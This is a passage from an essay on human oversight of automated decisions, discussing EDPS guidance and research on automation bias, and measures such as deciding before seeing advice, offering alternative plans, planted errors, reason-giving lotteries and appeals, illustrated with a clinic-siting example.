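In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance titled *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The guidance adopts four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, though it doesn't interpret the law. The conditions require a reviewer to have a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the authority to override them, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to protect the people affected.

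Explanations help with only the second condition, and not always. The EDPS warns that they tend to describe how a system works in routine cases, while reviewers are most needed in unusual ones.

Two of its examples show why the other conditions matter. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In a 2025 study for the European Commission, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The clinic official may have all the information and authority she needs and still not object if she knows that her minister wants North to win.

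The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as automated if their reviewers rely on it heavily. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but it makes the organisation responsible for noticing that reliance.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers to think before they see the advice has the most experimental support of the measures that agencies could take. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to choose before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants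 gave the worst ratings to the versions that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

In a 2025 study that Buijsman cites, Sander de Jong and colleagues gave people only partial explanations, so that they had to do some of the reasoning themselves. This also reduced overreliance and improved their overall performance.

The main drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's recommendation is that they may cling to their first answer. In a 2023 study, Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to identify deceptive hotel reviews, then showed them the output of an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. When the AI disagreed, people kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Their final answers were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people who had no AI. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found something similar in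 *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, although they took no longer.

Having people decide before they see the software's recommendation can raise both the share of wrong recommendations they reject (r in the override arithmetic) and the share of right ones they reject (f). This measure is therefore more useful when the software is often wrong than when it is nearly always right.

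There seems to be no test with optimised plans, and an official can't draw up her own plan for thirty sites to compare with the software's. But she could spend half an hour listing the problems she knows of at each site. If she has written down that the road to South floods, she is less likely to forget it when she reads on the form that the plan is optimal. The ministry could also require her to say how the plan deals with each item on her list.

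### Several good plans instead of one

Software can offer a reviewer a choice. It first finds the best score, then looks for different plans that score almost as well:

find the plan that differs most from the best one, subject to: score ≥ (1 − ε) × best score

Here ε is the loss the ministry is willing to consider. For the clinics, the best score is 90.

| Permitted loss (ε) | Minimum score | Plans the official would see |
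|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5 | East and South; North and East |
| 15% | 76.5 | The same two, and South and West |
| 20% | 72 | The same three, and North and West |

With a permitted loss of 5 per cent, the official sees that East gets a clinic either way, and that choosing North over South means reaching 4 fewer people. If she knows about the floods, she can switch to the other plan without designing one herself. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that this should make disagreement easier.

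Nobody appears to have tested directly whether seeing alternative plans helps reviewers to reject bad ones. The alternatives also use the same data. If the cost given for East's clinic leaves out staff, both plans on the 5 per cent list are unaffordable, and the official may become more confident in the wrong figure because both plans include the clinic.

Each alternative plan requires roughly one more run of the solver and gives the official more to read. Offering a choice also makes favouritism easier. A minister who wants a clinic in his own constituency can pick the North and East plan and truthfully say that the software offered it. The agency should therefore record why it chose one plan over the others.

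### Planted errors

Airport security services use software called Threat Image Projection to measure whether screeners are paying attention. It occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into an X-ray of a passenger's luggage, then shows the screener whether they caught it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions.

This would supply r, which agencies' records almost never contain. Suppose the ministry slips 20 altered plans into an official's work and she rejects 8. Her observed detection rate is 40 per cent, but with so few plans the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 64 per cent. With 100 altered plans and 40 rejections, the range narrows to roughly 30 to 50 per cent. A ministry with only one real plan a year could use old or invented plans.

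Planted errors may also give reviewers a reason to check. In the earlier example, with 1 wrong plan in 200, the official spent 100 hours on phone calls for each mistake she found. If the agency adds a mistake to 10 of the other plans, the same 100 hours could uncover 11 mistakes, or about one every nine hours. The agency planted ten of these, so the time is well spent only if the habit of checking helps her find the real one.

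The EDPS cites research on process control in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. No published study seems to have tested planted errors with public officials who review optimised plans.

The result would also depend heavily on which mistakes the agency plants. Planting only typing errors would make the result look too good, since participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught these far more often than mistakes that required specialist knowledge to spot. The agency also has to make sure that no altered plan takes effect, and some officials will resent the tests.

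### Reasons for saying yes

Counsellors in Poland and immigration officials in Britain had to write reasons only when they departed from the software's recommendation, which gave them an incentive to agree with it. Agencies could remove this incentive by requiring reasons for every decision, but that would take a lot of time. If each set of reasons took ten minutes to write, an official with 40 recommendations a day would spend six hours and forty minutes writing.

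A lottery would take less time. After the official has made all 40 decisions, the computer picks five at random, and she spends 50 minutes writing reasons for those. Each decision has the same one-in-eight chance of being picked, so she can't save work by agreeing with the recommendation.

The lottery's weakness is that most overrides would no longer come with written reasons, which auditors can use to look for discrimination. An agency could require a one-line reason for every decision, whether it follows or overrides the recommendation, and use the lottery to select which decisions need a longer one.

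No study seems to have tested equal burdens directly. Beck and colleagues' experiment shows only that extra work for one choice shifts people towards the other. Officials may also write "I agree with the analysis" every time, so it might be more useful to ask which fact they checked and what would have changed their mind. For the clinics, a good answer would be that the official phoned South to check its figure of 54, and would have chosen North if the figure had been below 50.

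### Publishing the objective before using it

Reviewers can't correct faults in the goal a system is given. The EDPS agrees with Green that human oversight needs support from institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use. Article 27 of the AI Act partly meets this need. It requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe how humans will oversee it. They must report the results to a regulator, but they don't need the public's approval.

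Buijsman observes that people can object to a system as a whole if they know its goals, its objective function and how well it performs, even if nobody can explain its inner workings. He adds that this knowledge doesn't help them challenge an individual decision. For a clinic plan, the objection to the system may matter most, since everybody's result depends on the same formula.

Boston's experience suggests that publishing general aims isn't enough. The ministry could publish the plans that different weights would produce, so people could see what each principle would mean in practice.

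But they could also see which principle would get them a clinic, and argue for that one. To reduce this temptation, the ministry could use examples from several past years and fix the weights before the new applications arrive. The process might take months, and well-organised districts would probably dominate it. Apparently nobody has directly tested whether this kind of public review leads to better objectives, and such a review can't catch a wrong figure that somebody enters afterwards.

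### Appeals when somebody else must lose

People affected by a plan often know things that the reviewer doesn't and that aren't in the software's data. The EDPS recommends clear ways for them to appeal and report errors, and the privacy laws already let individuals contest many automated decisions.

In 2021, Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer proposed letting people suggest a different decision rule and have it tested against the system's own. Buijsman objects that with an opaque model, nobody is sure what the current rule is. An optimisation system doesn't have this problem, because its objective and constraints are written down. A district could propose a new weight or a corrected figure, and the ministry could run the solver again and publish the result.

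But in a plan with a fixed budget, a successful appeal takes something from somebody else. Suppose North proves that its clinic would reach 55 people, not 50. North and East would now reach 91, one more than East and South, so South loses its clinic. South then appeals and shows that it would reach 56, which raises the total for East and South to 92, and North loses its clinic again. To avoid repeated reversals, the ministry would need to collect corrections from all the districts by one deadline and then solve the problem once more. An agency that allocates thousands of homes could keep a few in reserve for successful appeals, but a ministry that can afford only two clinics could not keep one in reserve.

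There seems to be no direct test of how often appeals correct optimised plans. Appeals delay the start of building, and districts with their own analysts will be better at using them. Districts also have an incentive to report only the errors that hurt them. If South's road floods for three months a year, South has no reason to mention it, while North has a strong reason to, but only if the ministry publishes the figure for South and the assumption that the road stays dry.
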